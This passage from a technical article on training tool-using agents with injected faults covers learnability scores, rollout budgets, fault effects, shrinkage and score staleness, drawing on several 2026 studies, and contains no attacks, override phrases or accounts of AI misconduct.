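| 16 | 44% | 19% | 56% |
| 32 | 19% | 3% | 81% |
| 64 | 4% | 0.1% | 96% |

With more rollouts, the mixed-group rule keeps more of the hard faults but also more of the easy ones, because a single failure in 64 is enough to make a group mixed. A trainer who adds rollouts should therefore replace the rule with limits on the pass rate. With limits of 20% and 80%, eight rollouts per fault keep 93% of faults whose true pass rate is 50%, 19% of those at 10% and 6% of those at 95%. With 32 rollouts, the figures are over 99%, 4% and 0.1%.

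Narrow limits don't work with few rollouts. Guo and colleagues allow a margin of 0.1 around 50%. With eight rollouts, only a four-four split falls within that margin, and a fault with a true rate of 50% produces that split just 27% of the time.

Suppose 60 of the shop agent's 200 faults are impossible to survive, 40 have a pass rate of 10%, 60 have one of 50% and 40 have one of 95%. After eight rollouts each, about 77 faults show no successes, and about 17 of these have a pass rate of 10%. Running another eight rollouts on each of the 77 would take about 620 rollouts and reveal at least one success on about ten of the 17. Adjusting the measured zeros upward takes no extra rollouts. *Where Groups Split* (2026) applies a Jeffreys adjustment to pass rates of 0% and 100%, which in its standard form adds half a success and half a failure. No successes in eight then counts as 5.6%, so the fault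 keeps a small chance of selection.

For very hard faults, even one success can take many rollouts. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, a trainer needs 14 rollouts at a pass rate of 20%, 29 at 10%, 59 at 5% and 299 at 1%. In *CoScale-RL*, Chen, Gao and Wu (2026) estimate that a stable gradient on a maths problem with 0.1% accuracy may take 10,000 or more rollouts, which would contain about ten successes. They leave problems below 5% accuracy out of reinforcement learning until the model has been trained on more worked solutions.

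Long tasks make this worse because success is rare and each run takes many steps. In *SaaS-Bench*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on 106 office workflows in real business software. The best agents, including Claude Opus 4.7, completed 3.8% of them, and Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 175 steps per run. At that pass rate, it takes 78 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success, or about 13,600 steps for one fault. The failures are probably concentrated in certain tasks, so some tasks would take far more runs.

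### How often two faults end up in the wrong order

Guo and colleagues prove a limit on ranking mistakes. Suppose two faults have true pass rates at distances Δ₁ and Δ₂ from the 50% target, with Δ₁ the smaller. If each gets at least n rollouts, the chance that the measured rates put them in the wrong order is at most

4 × exp(−(2/9)(Δ₂ − Δ₁)² n)

For a gap of 0.1, such as between pass rates of 50% and 40%, the limit falls below 5% at about 1,970 rollouts per fault. For 200 faults, that would be 394,000 rollouts, more than Pu and colleagues used in their entire training run. With fewer than 25 rollouts, the formula gives a value above 1 even for the largest possible gap, so it provides no information.

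The true error is much smaller. The binomial distribution gives it directly if the trainer settles ties by a coin toss:

| Rollouts per fault | 50% against 40% | 50% against 20% | 50% against 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% | 31% | 19% |
| 8 | 45% | 19% | 6% |
| 16 | 41% | 7% | 1% |
| 32 | 33% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| 64 | 22% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Distinguishing 50% from 40% with a 5% error takes about 190 rollouts, a tenth of the number the formula gives. Distinguishing 50% from 20% with the same error takes about 20 rollouts, while the formula gives 219.

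Much of the looseness comes from the proof. Guo and colleagues show that the order must be right if each measured rate is within a third of the gap from its true value. They then use Hoeffding's inequality, a general limit on how far an average is likely to stray, to bound the chance that either rate falls outside that range. Allowing half the gap instead of a third would also guarantee the right order, and would cut 1,970 to about 880. The rest of the excess arises because the proof counts a mistake whenever either rate strays that far, even if the order is still right. The formula is therefore a poor basis for setting a training budget.

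The mistakes that remain common are the least harmful. A fault with a 40% pass rate has a learnability of 0.24, only 4% below the maximum, so it hardly matters whether the trainer ranks it above or below one at 50%. Misplacing a fault at 10% would matter more, because its learnability is only 0.09, but with eight rollouts the trainer does so only 6% of the time.

### Picking a good quarter of the pool

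Suppose the true pass rates of the 200 faults are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and the trainer keeps the 50 with the highest measured learnability. The average true learnability of those 50 depends on the number of rollouts:

| Rollouts per fault | Total rollouts | True learnability of the chosen 50 | Share of the possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (random choice) | 0 | 0.167 | 0% |
| 4 | 800 | 0.210 | 55% |
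| 8 | 1,600 | 0.222 | 71% |
| 16 | 3,200 | 0.232 | 84% |
| 32 | 6,400 | 0.238 | 91% |
| 64 | 12,800 | 0.241 | 95% |
| Perfect knowledge | – | 0.245 | 100% |

Eight rollouts give 71% of the benefit of perfect knowledge, and eight more add only 13 percentage points. This result favours using few rollouts, but it assumes a pool with a wide range of pass rates. If most faults were nearly impossible, lucky passes on them would displace more of the few useful faults.

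Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) found a similar contrast between choosing and ranking in *Identical Runs, Different Results*. They had coding agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, and ran each of six pairings of agent and model 52 times. When they compared two pairings on three runs each, the weaker one came out ahead in 28% to 44% of cases. They estimate that telling two agents on the same model apart would take about 39 to 113 runs of each. Yet the best rule-abiding program from three attempts was reliably better than the program from a single attempt. The parallel with choosing faults is imperfect, because they could measure each finished program almost exactly, while a trainer has only a noisy measurement of each fault.

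### Why the top scores are too high

Faults reach the top of a ranking partly because they are good and partly because of luck in their rollouts. Suppose all 200 faults have a true pass rate of 10%, so each has a true learnability of 0.09. After eight rollouts each, the top 50 have an average measured pass rate of 24% and an average plug-in score of 0.175, almost twice the true value. The n/(n−1) correction raises the score further, to 0.200, because it removes the bias for a fault picked in advance but not for one picked because of its high score.

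Shrinkage, which also underlies the partial pooling of fault families, reduces this error by moving each measured rate towards the average of the pool:

adjusted rate = pool average + w × (measured rate − pool average)

w = V / (V + average of p(1−p)/n)

V is the variance of the true pass rates across faults. If these rates differ a lot, w is close to 1 and the adjustment barely changes the measured rates. In the example, V is zero, so w is zero and every adjusted rate is 10%, which is the true rate.

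Shrinkage can also change which faults the trainer picks. Suppose the pool's average pass rate is 20%, with a standard deviation of 15 points between faults. With eight rollouts, w is 0.57. A fault with three successes gets an adjusted rate of 30%, and one with five successes gets 44%. Their plug-in learnability is identical, but because most faults in the pool are hard, the true pass rate of the fault with five successes is probably closer to 50%.

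The trainer has to estimate V from the same noisy results, and the variance of the measured rates overstates it. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran agents up to 64 times per question on GAIA and another benchmark. They calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in single results that comes from differences between questions. For GPT-4o on the hardest GAIA questions, it was 0.43 with two trials per question and 0.30 with all 64. A trainer who relied on two trials would overestimate the differences and shrink the measured rates too little. The trainer can correct for this by subtracting the average of p̂(1−p̂)/(n−1), an unbiased estimate of the noise, from the variance of the measured rates.

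Fresh rollouts also remove the selection bias. Once training begins, the first new group on each chosen fault gives an estimate that was not used to choose that fault.

### How much real agents vary

The calculations so far treat rollouts as independent draws with a fixed pass rate. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) provide the largest set of measurements of how much repeated runs differ. They tested three models in two software frameworks, each at two temperature settings, which control how randomly a model picks its words. They ran each configuration ten times on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 rollouts. The best and worst of ten identical runs differed in overall score by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, depending on the configuration.

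Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes the output repeatable, did not remove the variation, because rounding and the way servers group requests introduce small differences. Temperature zero also lowered the score of the coding model DeepSWE-preview from 31.4% to 20.4% in one framework. A trainer who scored faults at temperature zero would therefore measure a different policy from the one that generates the training rollouts.

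Runs usually separated within the first 1% of their length. In one example, two runs at temperature zero were identical for 93 tokens. Then the agent chose to search for a piece of code in one run and to check the source in the other. In the first run it looked in a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while in the second it searched the whole directory and fixed the bug. Because dozens of tool calls follow, a small early difference has many chances to change the result.

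In the same data, DeepSWE-preview solved 52.9% of problems at least once in five attempts and 15.5% all five times when run in the other framework. The chance that five attempts at a randomly chosen problem include both a success and a failure is the difference, 37.4%. For the stronger Devstral-2, it was 27.1%.

Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, found similar inconsistency in longer scientific tasks. They varied the instructions, time limit and model, and ran each configuration five times. In 42% of configurations, the agent finished in some runs but not in others. They then calculated how many runs per configuration would give a reliability of 0.8, meaning that 80% of the variation in average scores reflects real differences. If I is the intraclass correlation, that number is

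n = 4(1 − I) / I

It ranged from 4.4 to 9.6 across their four tasks. But on a multiple-choice task where the configurations barely differed, it rose to 54 once they excluded runs that made no real attempt.

The same formula applies to faults. If the true pass rates average 50% with a standard deviation of 30 points, seven rollouts per fault are enough for a reliability of 0.8. If the standard deviation is 10 points, it takes 96 rollouts per fault. Eight rollouts can therefore be enough for a list of faults with widely varying pass rates but too few for a list that an earlier filter has already narrowed to medium difficulty.

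### Why a benchmark needs fewer runs per task

Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark for each agent, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Nine rollouts per task is a poor guide for single faults, because the precision comes from averaging over 500 tasks, which makes 4,500 rollouts per agent. To detect a rise from 50% to 52% on one fault in one task, the formula used for recovery rates gives about 9,800 rollouts before training and the same number after it. The single fault takes more because pass-or-fail results vary most when the success rate is near 50%, while many benchmark tasks always pass or always fail and so add little noise to the average.

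A trainer could therefore learn from relatively few runs whether a whole family of faults still causes trouble, though not whether the groups on any one task will be mixed. For estimating an average over tasks, extra tasks help more than repeated runs. Mustahsan and colleagues compare two ways to divide 400 runs among questions that differ a lot in difficulty. Four runs on each of 100 questions give a standard error 68% lower than 40 runs on each of ten. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, treating all 400 results as separate tasks understated the standard error, giving 0.025 instead of the correct 0.073.

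### Rollouts for each decision

The figures below apply to the shop agent's 200 faults on one task. The last column uses Pu and colleagues' 2,880 rollouts per training step.

| Decision | Accuracy | Rollouts per fault | Total | Training steps' worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a top quarter | 71% of the possible gain | 8 | 1,600 | 0.6 |
| Pick a top quarter | 84% of the possible gain | 16 | 3,200 | 1.1 |
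| Drop hopeless faults | 5% chance of dropping one with a 20% pass rate | 14 | 2,800 | 1.0 |
| Drop hopeless faults | 5% chance of dropping one with a 10% pass rate | 29 | 5,800 | 2.0 |
| Order two faults at 50% and 20% | 5% chance of a mistake | 20 | 4,000 | 1.4 |
| Order two faults at 50% and 40% | 5% chance of a mistake | 190 | 38,000 | 13 |

Dropping hopeless faults safely takes more rollouts than picking a reasonable top quarter, because only a long series of failures can rule out an occasional success. The rollout totals for dropping faults are upper limits, since the trainer can stop testing a fault after its first success. Ranking faults precisely is hard to justify with any number of rollouts, because it mostly separates faults of nearly equal value.

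These numbers measure how accurately a trainer picks faults. The agent's progress may depend only weakly on that accuracy, as it seemed to in the MoPPS tests. Those tests used maths questions, and faults in long agent runs could behave differently.

A direct test would start with one pool of faults and 64 rollouts on each. The trainer would rank the faults by learnability using only the first four rollouts and select the top quarter, then do the same with the first eight, 16 and 32. It would train a copy of the agent on each set and one more on a random quarter, giving every copy the same total compute, including its scoring rollouts. To detect a 2-point difference on 500 new tasks, the trainer would need about nine evaluation runs per copy, and several training runs per setting to average out luck in training. If eight rollouts did as well as 32, the trainer would have little reason to run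 more than eight. If no copy beat the one trained on random faults, more rollouts wouldn't help, and learnability would probably be the wrong score for choosing faults.

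## Whether a mixed pass rate reflects the fault or the task

A group of eight rollouts with four passes looks equally promising whether the agent is struggling with the fault or fails that task half the time without it. Four invented faults for the shop agent show the difference. "Best possible" is the pass rate of an ideal agent under the same fault, and regret is how far the agent's own pass rate falls below it.

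| Fault | Pass rate without it | Pass rate with it | Best possible | Learnability | Fault effect | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong price, in a hard task where the price doesn't matter | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Cancellation tool times out once | 0.9 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Cancellation tool is down, but another tool can cancel | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cancellation tool is down and nothing else can cancel | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

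Learnability gives the wrong price and the timeout the same score. But the wrong price changes nothing, so training on it only gives the agent practice at a hard task, which it could get with working tools. Fault effect ranks the two outages first, although neither gives GRPO a mixed group, and it scores the hopeless one the same as the other. Regret separates the outages, but it also gives the wrong price and the timeout the same score, because it counts every avoidable failure, whatever the cause.

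For groups to be mixed because of the fault, the pass rate with the fault should therefore be well away from 0% and 100%, and the fault effect should be large. Only the timeout meets both conditions. Of every 100 runs with the timeout, 50 fail, and about 40 of those would have passed without it.

### Where the variation comes from

Suppose a trainer runs many tasks under randomly drawn faults. If p is the pass rate for one task under one fault draw (which calls fail, and how), and p̄ is the overall pass rate, the variance of the results splits into three parts:

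p̄(1−p̄) = variance between tasks + variance between fault draws on the same task + average of p(1−p)

The last part comes from the agent's own sampling, since the agent can pass one run and fail the next even when the task and the fault draw are fixed. Suppose the shop agent averages an 80% pass rate on half its tasks and 20% on the rest, and the fault draw moves each rate up or down by ten points. The overall pass rate is 50% and the total variance is 0.25. Of that, 0.09 comes from the tasks, 0.01 from the fault draws and 0.15 from the agent's sampling. The faults account for only 4% of the variance, even though the results look ideal for training on faults.

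Differences between tasks are large. In *EVA-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for voice agents, the choice of scenario explains 27% to 31% of the variance in task completion. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 33% of the variance in its data to tasks within a benchmark and another 26% to the choice of benchmark. A trainer who tests each fault on different tasks can therefore mistake a hard task for a harmful fault. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), an exploratory study tested each class of fault on different tasks and appeared to find a harmful effect, so the researchers ran the same 50 tasks under both faults in the next study.

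Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, measured how much of the variance in an agent's results on a task comes from the fault draw. The agent, a 2-billion-parameter model, handled requests in a simulated back office where each eligible tool call had a 25% chance of a fault. For each of 16 tasks, Sakib fixed eight draws and ran the agent eight times under each. The draw accounted for 33% to 38% of the variance within a task before training and 44% to 53% after 100 training steps. Sakib calls this percentage the luck share. It depends heavily on the design of the environment. An early version had a luck share of only 3%, and Sakib then adjusted the faults to raise it.

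The luck share shows how far random draws inflate learnability. If it is λ, then

average learnability under a fixed draw = (1 − λ) × p(1−p)

where p is now the task's pass rate over all draws. With a luck share of 50%, half the apparent learnability comes from some rollouts meeting easier faults than others.

About 13% of Sakib's groups were uniform when each rollout had its own fault draw, but 52% to 54% were when all eight rollouts shared one. Many of the mixed groups in the usual design, with separate draws, are therefore probably mixed because the rollouts faced different faults. Sharing the draw seemed to help even though it produced more uniform groups. Agents trained with shared draws passed 66.8% of test runs with faults, compared with 61.8% for agents trained with separate draws. Shared draws did better in all three pairs of runs, though learning during training did not meet Sakib's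 preregistered criterion.

### Measuring a fault's effect on whole rollouts

For a tool that is unreliable throughout the run, branching saves little, so the trainer has to compare complete rollouts with and without the fault. With n rollouts in each arm, the estimated effect has a standard error of

√( [p₀(1−p₀) + p₁(1−p₁)] / n )

where p₀ is the pass rate without the fault and p₁ the pass rate with it. For the single timeout and eight rollouts per arm, this gives an effect of 40 points with a standard error of 21. The control arm is cheap because one clean group serves every fault on the same task.

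In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) made 450 such comparisons, matching each run with faults to a fault-free run on the same task with the same random seed. To choose realistic faults, they classified 57,240 discussions of software problems from 1,774 public tool servers. With faults, the average task-completion score fell 60%, from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10.

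In 12% of the runs, however, no fault fired. Without those runs, the drop was 67%. A trainer who wants to know the effect of adding the fault to the environment should keep every run, since the fault will also fail to fire in some training rollouts. Dropping the runs where no fault fired shows how much harm the fault does when it occurs, but it can bias the comparison because the agent's actions partly determine whether the fault fires. In 17 of the 55 runs where no fault fired, the agent had made no tool calls.

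The size of the drop is also a poor guide to what training could achieve. In 91% of the draws from this fault list, the fault was permanent, so the tool kept failing however often the agent called it. Some of the lost score may have been impossible for any agent to recover.

### Fixing in advance what the agent can recover

*Bench2Robust* deals with this by deciding before each run whether recovery is possible, and how:

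- Retry: the original tool still works apart from passing errors, so calling it again can succeed.
- Switch: the program blocks one tool for the whole run, and the agent has to find another that does the same job.
- Unsolvable: the program blocks every route, and the agent should stop and hand the customer over to a person.

Without this control, blind retrying can look like skill. Under the benchmark's random faults, each call gets a new random result, and no tool fails more than twice in a row. An agent that repeats every failed call up to twice will therefore get past every explicit error, even a refused permission or a renamed parameter. An agent that checks what went wrong and looks for another tool may do no better. The switch runs distinguish these agents, because repeating a blocked call never works. Random faults can also make a good decision fail, for example when an agent sensibly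 retries and the fault happens to persist.

The labels give the trainer most of the information needed to calculate regret. If the task itself is solvable, regret is 1 − p in the retry and switch runs and zero in the unsolvable ones. But if the agent can't distinguish a fault from another that needs the opposite response, regret stays high however long training lasts.

*Bench2Robust* tested seven models on ten sets of tasks, and faults lowered the pass rate in 69 of the 70 combinations, by up to 46.7 percentage points. The one increase, of six points, came from a set of 50 tasks. The smallest sets carry five to seven points of noise, so that increase and several of the smaller drops may be chance. The largest and smallest drops came from the same 4-billion-parameter model, which fell from 71.9% to 25.2% on one set of retail tasks and from 21.1% to 19.3% on telephone-support tasks. The effect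 of a fault setting therefore depends heavily on the task, and a trainer can't assume that an effect measured on one set of tasks holds for another.

The training groups in *Bench2Robust* create a further difficulty. Each has 16 rollouts, eight clean and eight with faults, and the program calculates all 16 advantages together. With a pass-or-fail reward, the variance in such a group would be

average of p₀(1−p₀) and p₁(1−p₁) + (p₀ − p₁)² / 4

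The second term reflects only the presence of the fault. For the single timeout, the two terms are 0.17 and 0.04. For either outage, they are 0.045 and 0.2025, which add up to 0.2475, just below the maximum of 0.25. The hopeless outage therefore looks like an almost perfect training group, although 82% of its variance comes only from whether the tool was down. The update would favour what the agent did in clean runs and discourage what it did in the others, even though the group contains no successful recovery. NoisyAgent, the training method of Chen and colleagues, avoids this by computing advantages separately for clean and disturbed rollouts.

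This also affects the finding that 38% of training tasks had no reward variance before partial credit was added. Partial credit gives a failed run up to 0.3, in proportion to the share of required actions it completed. If the 38% was measured on the mixed groups of 16, those tasks gave the same result with and without faults, and some of the other 62% may have varied only because half the rollouts had broken tools.

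Training modestly improved the 4-billion-parameter model, from 20.1% to 26.4% on 402 new retail tasks with faults. Adding notes to the prompt about alternative tools, recovery rules and past recovery rates raised the untrained model to 36.9%, and training and notes together gave 40.8%. Each trained model comes from a single run, and none of these comparisons isolates the benefit of deciding in advance what the agent can recover.

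### How precisely NoisyAgent can measure the gap

NoisyAgent uses the fault effect to control the difficulty of training. From the 64 rollouts on each task, it computes

Δ = share of clean rollouts that pass − share of disturbed rollouts that pass

Training begins without disturbances. When Δ for a type of disturbance falls below 0.05, the program makes that type harder and applies it to more rollouts.

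Before training, the 8-billion-parameter model passed about 35% of ordinary retail runs and 24% of disturbed ones. Taking both rates as 35%, with 32 rollouts in each arm, the standard error of Δ for one task is

√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65 / 32) = 0.12

which is more than twice the threshold. If the true gap were 0.15, the measured gap would still fall below 0.05 about 20% of the time, and the program would make the disturbance harder too soon. If the agent had adapted completely, the measured gap would stay above 0.05 about 34% of the time. Averaging over a batch of 32 tasks reduces the standard error to 0.02, and both mistakes become rare.

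The batch may be smaller than that, because the paper's main text gives 32 tasks with 64 rollouts each but the appendix lists 16 tasks with 32 rollouts each. With the appendix's numbers, the standard errors would be 0.17 for a task and 0.04 for a batch, barely below the threshold. They would be even larger early in training, when only a few rollouts are disturbed.

The rule can therefore be applied to a type of fault but not to a single fault. Chen and colleagues use eight kinds of disturbance, four from users and four from tools. If each task had only one kind, the larger batch would contain four tasks per kind, and the standard error for each kind would be 0.06. Combining eight batches would bring it back to 0.02. To measure one fault on one task that precisely, the trainer would need about 1,000 rollouts with the fault and 1,000 without it.

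A small gap can also mean that the agent fails either way. On travel-booking tasks, the untrained model passed 1.75% of ordinary runs and 0.75% of disturbed ones. The gap is 0.01, so the rule would count the agent as adapted and make the disturbance harder, even though the agent lost more than half of its few successes. A trainer can avoid this mistake by computing Δ only from tasks that the agent often passes with working tools.

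Chen and colleagues removed parts of the method in turn and tested each version on food-delivery tasks:

| Version | Pass rate with disturbances | Pass rate without |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 21.5% | 22.25% |
| Difficulty fixed throughout | 20.0% | 21.5% |
| No disturbances in training | 16.0% | 21.25% |
| Disturbances in every rollout | 13.25% | 14.75% |
| Before training | 11.75% | 13.75% |

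Training with disturbances added 5.5 points under disturbed conditions but only one point under ordinary ones, so the agent seems to have learned about the disturbances and not just the tasks. Adjusting the difficulty added only 1.5 points, which could be chance, and had a much smaller effect than keeping some rollouts clean.

### What a failure under a fault proves

Even a well-measured fault effect doesn't show what the agent did wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied this with 1,191 runs in which tools gave false information. Each agent was tested only on tasks it had first solved with working tools. This screen removes tasks the agent can't solve, but a task the agent passes half the time has a 50% chance of getting through, and the agent would then fail half its later runs on that task even without a fault.

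In one fault, an airline tool reports that it has changed a flight but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again. In the main analysis, 101 of 141 runs relied on the false report. In 17 of those 101, the agent had seen the unchanged reservation before relying on the report. In 27 it saw the reservation only afterwards, and in 57 it never did. Only the first 17 are evidence that agents ignore information that contradicts a tool, because in the other 84 the agent hadn't checked in time.

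A pass rate combines these cases, although they call for different training. An agent that never checks needs rollouts in which checking leads to success, while one that checks but ignores the result needs to learn to act on what it finds. Checking varied greatly between models. GPT-5.6 Luna read the reservation before relying on the report in all 29 of its runs, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in none of its 30.

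Small details of the environment also changed the results. When He and colleagues removed a cue that prompted agents to read the reservation again, agents relied on the false report in all 115 runs, up from 76. A trainer who rewrote a tool's messages could therefore turn a fault with mixed results into one that always leads to failure. Even with the same fault and agent, the timing of the contradicting evidence varied within 11 of 89 sets of repeated runs.

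### How unevenly faults hurt

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, tested 21 models on 199 short tool-use tasks with 22 kinds of disturbance. They also trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 16 of these disturbances, leaving out all six that affect how a call executes. The last two columns compare that model with a version trained on clean data.

| What the disturbance changes | Example | Typical loss of accuracy | Loss after clean training | Loss after training with disturbances |
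|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent reads | Typing mistakes in the request | Under 5 points | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Which tools are available | A second tool with the same name | 10 to 20 points | 14.3 points | 14.7 points |
| Execution of the call | The first call times out | About 30 points | 31.5 points | 23.1 points |
| Information for choosing a tool | Misleading descriptions of speed or cost | About 40 points | 45.0 points | 33.1 points |

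Each single-model loss has a margin of error of about seven points, but the differences between categories are much larger.

The last two columns also show that a large fault effect doesn't guarantee that training will reduce it. Duplicate tools lowered the model's score by 14 points both before and after it trained on them. Execution errors became less harmful although the model had never trained on them. In another test, accuracy with misleading tool information was 18.8% after clean training, 23.0% after training only on the first two categories, and 30.3% when training included the misleading information. More than a third of the gain came from training on other kinds of disturbance, which no score based on a fault's own pass rate can capture.

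The improvement on execution errors calls for some caution, because in these tests the first call always fails and a correct second call earns full credit, even after a refused permission. Zhou and colleagues attribute the improvement to more persistent retrying, and the model did give up less often. *Bench2Robust* warns that this behaviour can pass for skill. A test with permanently blocked tools would show whether the model had learned anything more than to keep retrying.

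### What would settle the choice

*Bench2Robust* comes closest to comparing the scores with what agents learned. It gives pass rates for nine types of fault before and after training, with the recovery notes in the prompt both times. Training raised the pass rate by 12.5 points for renamed parameters, 10.5 for wrong facts and 10.2 for refused permissions, all of which started below 30%. It added only 1.0 point for malformed responses, which started at 36.8% and so had the highest learnability.

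Across the nine types, the correlation between starting pass rate and gain is −0.78, which would support choosing faults by their effect. But starting rates that came out too low by chance would produce the same pattern, and the correlation is +0.32 when starting rates are measured without the notes. One run could also contain several types of fault. The comparison therefore doesn't show which score is better.

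A direct test would take a few hundred pairs of tasks and faults, with clean pass rates that vary widely, and run the agent 64 times on each pair and 64 times on each task without faults. The trainer would then train five copies of the agent with the same compute:

- one on the pairs with the highest learnability
- one on those with the largest fault effect
- one on those with the highest regret, leaving out faults that the trainer knows to be unsolvable
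- one on pairs with a pass rate between 20% and 80% and a fault effect of at least 30 points
- one on the same tasks as the learnability copy, but with working tools

The trainer would test all five copies on new tasks, both without faults and with them, and the faults would include permanently blocked tools. If the learnability copy handled faults no better than the copy trained with working tools, its mixed groups would mostly have reflected the tasks rather than the faults. If the copy trained on faults that met both conditions did best, measuring the fault effect would be worth the extra clean runs. If it only matched the learnability copy, the trainer could skip the clean runs and score faults by pass rate alone.

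## How long a score stays valid as the agent learns

A pass rate describes the policy that produced it, and every training step changes that policy. Training on a fault usually raises its pass rate, but training on other material can raise it too. For example, the model in *AgentRobustBench* got better at handling execution errors without training on them. A fault's score can therefore go out of date even when the agent isn't training on that fault, and the resulting error is the score's staleness.

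Suppose the shop agent's pass rate under a fault rises by 0.005 per training step. A score that is 35 steps old is then about 0.18 too low, which is as large as the sampling error of eight rollouts. Pu and colleagues' agent learned about this fast, going from passing 22.8% of test tasks to about 80% in 90 steps, an average gain of 0.006 per step. The agent in *LiteResearcher* gained 15.7 points on GAIA over about 700 steps, and at that rate a score would take about 800 steps to become 0.18 too low. Both rates are averages over many tasks, so the pass rate under a single fault could change much faster.

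The harm depends on where the pass rate started:

| Old pass rate | Pass rate 35 steps later | Learnability | Chance that a group of eight is mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22.5% | 0.05, then 0.17 | 34%, then 87% |
| 50% | 67.5% | 0.25, then 0.22 | 99%, then 96% |
| 80% | 97.5% | 0.16, then 0.02 | 83%, then 18% |

An outdated score does little harm if it is in the middle of the range. If it is near either end, the trainer keeps running faults the agent has already mastered and overlooks hard ones that have just become useful.

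### How many old results to use

Averaging over earlier groups reduces the sampling error, but those groups come from older policies. Suppose the agent meets the fault in a group of eight every ten steps, and the trainer averages the latest k groups. The average result is then 5(k−1) steps old, and the typical error is

√( p(1−p)/(8k) + (0.005 × 5(k−1))² )

With p(1−p) held at 0.25 for simplicity, this gives:

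| Groups averaged | Sampling error | Staleness | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.18 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 3 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 8 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.19 |

Averaging three groups works best here, and averaging all 64 rollouts is slightly worse than using only the latest eight. If the pass rate changed a fifth as fast, averaging nine groups would be best. The right amount of history therefore depends on how fast the agent learns, which differs between faults and which the trainer doesn't know in advance.

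### How quickly estimates went wrong

*DARE* compared several estimators during GRPO training of a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. The existing estimators had an average error above 0.25, which began to grow after about 40 steps. Two fresh sets of rollouts from the same policy differed by about 0.17, so no estimator could be expected to have an error much below that.

In a second test, each method picked questions whose pass rate it estimated at 50%. The table gives the average distance between 50% and the model's actual pass rate on those questions.

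| Basis of the estimate | Average distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.372 |
| The model's own rating of the question | 0.369 |
| Entropy of the model's answer | 0.312 |
| Stored results, unadjusted | 0.299 |
| MoPPS | 0.284 |
| Similarity to 256 questions run at each step | 0.278 |
| *DARE* | 0.189 |
| Fresh rollouts of every question | 0.169 |

Both MoPPS and the unadjusted version predict a success rate of about 50% for untried questions, so part of their error comes from missing results rather than old ones. The growth in error after step 40 is better evidence of staleness, because missing results become rarer as training continues.

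More accurate estimates made the model learn faster but hardly changed its final score. When all the estimators used the same selection rule, the final score on a 500-problem maths test was 69.8% with both *DARE*'s estimator and the model's own ratings, even though the model's ratings were almost as inaccurate as random choice. Random choice gave 67.4%.

Qu and colleagues tested a version of MoPPS that measured every question once before training and never updated the results. It did well early on, but later the correlation between its scores and the real pass rates fell, and so did the model's accuracy.

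*Train at the Moving Edge* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tracked 515 questions that had produced mixed groups at step 500 or step 1,000, and sorted them by the size of the update they caused (high, low or zero). A large fraction changed class between the two steps, but some of that movement is probably chance. A question with a constant 10% pass rate gives a mixed group of eight 57% of the time. Of such questions with a mixed group at one or both steps, 60% would have a mixed group at only one.

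None of these experiments tracked pass rates under injected faults, which could change differently from pass rates on maths questions. Once the shop agent learns to look up an order before repeating a cancellation, its pass rate may jump under every timeout on the list, while wrong prices stay as hard as before. The scores for a whole family of faults would then go out of date at once, instead of drifting at a steady 0.005 per step.

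### Discounting old results

MoPPS deals with drift by shrinking the old counts of successes and failures before adding new ones. With a discount factor λ, a starting count of 1 and s new successes, the success count becomes

new count = λ × old count + (1 − λ) × 1 + s

and the failure count changes in the same way. Suppose the shop agent passes two of eight runs under a fault, then three of eight, then seven of eight. Without discounting, the Beta distribution ends at Beta(13, 13), with a mean of 50%. With λ at 0.5 it ends at Beta(10, 6), with a mean of 63%, which is closer to the latest result.

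On the Countdown puzzle, Qu and colleagues found that a 3-billion-parameter model performed markedly worse when they removed the discount. It also did worse, with unstable estimates, when they kept only the latest results. Both findings fit the trade-off in the table of averaged groups. They switched discounting off for the MATH questions because training was fairly stable there. The best setting therefore varied by task even within one paper.

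Their proof gives little help in choosing λ. If the pass rate moves by at most δ between steps, the error ε of the estimate satisfies, with high probability,

ε(now) < λ × (ε(before) + δ) + (1 − λ)/2 + η

where η allows for sampling error. For any λ below 1, repeating this step leads to a limit above 0.5. A trainer who always guessed 50% would never be wrong by more than that.

A more practical weakness is that MoPPS discounts a question's counts only when it runs that question. If the shop agent last met a fault 100 steps ago, the fault's counts haven't changed since, and the estimate looks just as certain as it did then.

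### Tracking a pass rate that moves

Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Kalman Meets Curriculum*, correct this by making every estimate less certain after every training step. They use a Kalman filter, a standard method for following a moving quantity through noisy measurements. For each question, the filter stores an estimate of the log-odds of success and a variance P, which measures the uncertainty. It then alternates between two steps:

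1. Predict: after each training step, P grows by Q, an amount proportional to the size of the latest change in the model's weights. The estimate itself stays the same.
2. Update: when the model runs the question, the estimate moves part of the way towards the new result. The fraction is K = P / (P + R), where R is the sampling variance of the new result, about 1/(np(1−p)) for n rollouts. P then shrinks to (1 − K) × P.

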